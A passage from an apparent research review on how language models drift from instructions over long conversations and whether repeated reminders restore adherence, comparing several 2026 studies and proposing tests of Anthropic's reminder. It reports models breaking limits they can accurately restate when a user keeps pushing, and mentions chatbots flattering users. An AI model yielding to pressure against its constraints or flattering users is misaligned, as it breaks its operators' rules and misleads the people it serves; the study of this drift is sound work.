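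Changing the model's internal state worked better than a single instruction, but its effect also weakened over time, to a concept score of 0.69 in turn 10. Combining it with an instruction in every turn gave the highest score, 1.62.

### When the model can recite the rule it is breaking

Repetition should help most when a model has lost track of an instruction. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found that models can also drift from instructions they haven't lost track of. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote research proposals within fixed limits, such as a budget. Over six turns, the user asked them to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component.

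After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model in a side copy of the conversation to restate the limits. The restatements were 97% accurate on average, but the proposals often broke or stretched the limits. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations where this happened ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, which was stricter, the range was 42% to 99%. Human raters also found more violations than the automatic judge.

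In one version, the model had to review the original brief after turns 2 and 4. The table shows average adherence in the final proposal, on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Condition | Adherence |
|---|---|
| One turn, no pressure | 3.77 |
| Six turns with pressure | 3.45 |
| Six turns with pressure and two reviews of the brief | 3.46 |

After correcting for a change of judge, the reviews may have recovered over a third of the loss, although the last two rows show little difference. Opus judged every model's proposals in the second row, but the stricter GPT-5.4 judged Claude's in the third, and correcting for this would add roughly 0.12 to the third row. The reviews helped some models but not others.

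These reviews differ from a reminder because the model had to bring up the limits itself. But the experiment does show a case where repeating a rule may not be enough, because the user keeps asking for more and the model agrees even though it can state the limit. The same may be true of a chatbot that flatters a user, since it could probably recite the instruction to be candid.

### Where the results conflict

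Repetition helped more in some experiments than in others. In *DIAL* it preserved most of the effect of an instruction, in the ADHD conversations it slowed the decline by about a third at best, and in Kruthof's proposals it made only a small difference. The experiments used different models and measures, and they also put different pressure on the model. The later questions in *DIAL* gave the model no particular reason to avoid the concept, whereas Kruthof's user pushed for changes that made the limits harder to keep.

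The experiments also differ in when repetition began, which determines whether they can say anything about restoration.

| Experiment | Turns | When repetition began | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama chatbots | 8 | At the start | Prevention |
| Concept in each reply | 10 | At the start | Prevention |
| Simulated customers | At least 7 | Turn 4 | Both, but the averages mix them |
| Student with ADHD | 14 | After turn 4, when scores had already fallen | Both, and the results by interval separate them |
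| Research proposals | 6 | After turn 2 | Both, but only the final proposal counts |

Robinette and colleagues also tested repeating instructions. Leins and colleagues report that compliance improved by up to 79%, but that figure covers several methods, including summaries and a change to the attention weights.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that repeated instructions can restore adherence. A correction can improve the next reply, but the earlier mistakes stay in the context, and users won't correct every mistake. The paper concludes that drift can slow temporarily but can't reverse unless the context is cleared.

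This claim is too strong for individual replies, since one model returned to its word limit and the students who received their whole persona again recovered slightly. It fits the students' relapse in later turns quite well, but they may have relapsed because the software had removed the correction after one reply. A correction that stayed in the conversation might have worked for longer. Nobody seems to have compared removing the correction with keeping it, although operators have to choose between them.

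Studies also disagree about whether drift levels off. Dongre and colleagues found no steady growth, while the uncorrected students were still losing their symptoms after 14 turns. Leins and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, and that a customer-service agent keeps bringing up the customer's goal, whereas the student's friend never mentioned the persona. The students' decline had also slowed, from roughly 8 points in the first interval to 2.4 in later ones, so it might have levelled off in a longer conversation. In Kruthof's study, adherence stopped falling after turn 2, but the proposals kept getting more complicated.

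### How far this applies to consumer chatbots

The longest of these conversations lasted only 14 turns, about the length at which Microsoft began to worry about Bing. Many of the conversations that Anthropic's reminder is meant for must be much longer, so they can contain far more bad replies for the model to copy.

The simulated users also didn't react as people would. The student's friend stayed sympathetic whatever the student wrote. A real user who notices a colder reply may complain, and the chatbot may then apologise and go back to its old behaviour, as Claude seems to have done with Mary Vale. A test whose simulated user never objects would miss this relapse.

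Kruthof found drift in commercial models from 2026, as did Leins and colleagues. These results are more relevant to current products than the evidence from the older Llama 2 and Gemma 2. None of the experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2.

Most of the instructions were also easier to check than the ones in Anthropic's reminder. A program can detect French, and a judge can count bullet points, but "be candid without being unkind" is harder to score. Restoring adherence could be easier for Anthropic than in the ADHD study, though no one has published a test. A model playing a student with ADHD has to keep up behaviour that differs from its usual manner, while Anthropic trains Claude to be candid, so a reminder to be candid is meant to return it to its usual behaviour.

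The largest gap concerns the complaints about abrupt changes of tone, because three of the studies didn't measure whether a reader would notice one. Li and colleagues measured general knowledge, *DIAL* measured fluency, and the judge in *Drift No More?* considered whether a message suited the situation. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how natural the conversations were. They also left out personas that had shown little drift in earlier work, so their results don't show what a correction does when there is little drift to correct.

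Anthropic already has much of what it needs for a better test. It has had newer models continue real conversations that users shared as feedback. It could repeat this with two copies of each conversation, adding the reminder to only one. Comparing the two would show how often the reminder gets Claude to correct course in its next reply, and whether readers find the correction abrupt.

Those conversations can't show how the original user would have responded. To measure that, Anthropic could withhold the reminder from a small random share of long conversations, then compare adherence, complaints and tone over the next ten turns. It would have to exclude conversations with signs of a crisis, because withholding safety instructions there for an experiment would be hard to justify.
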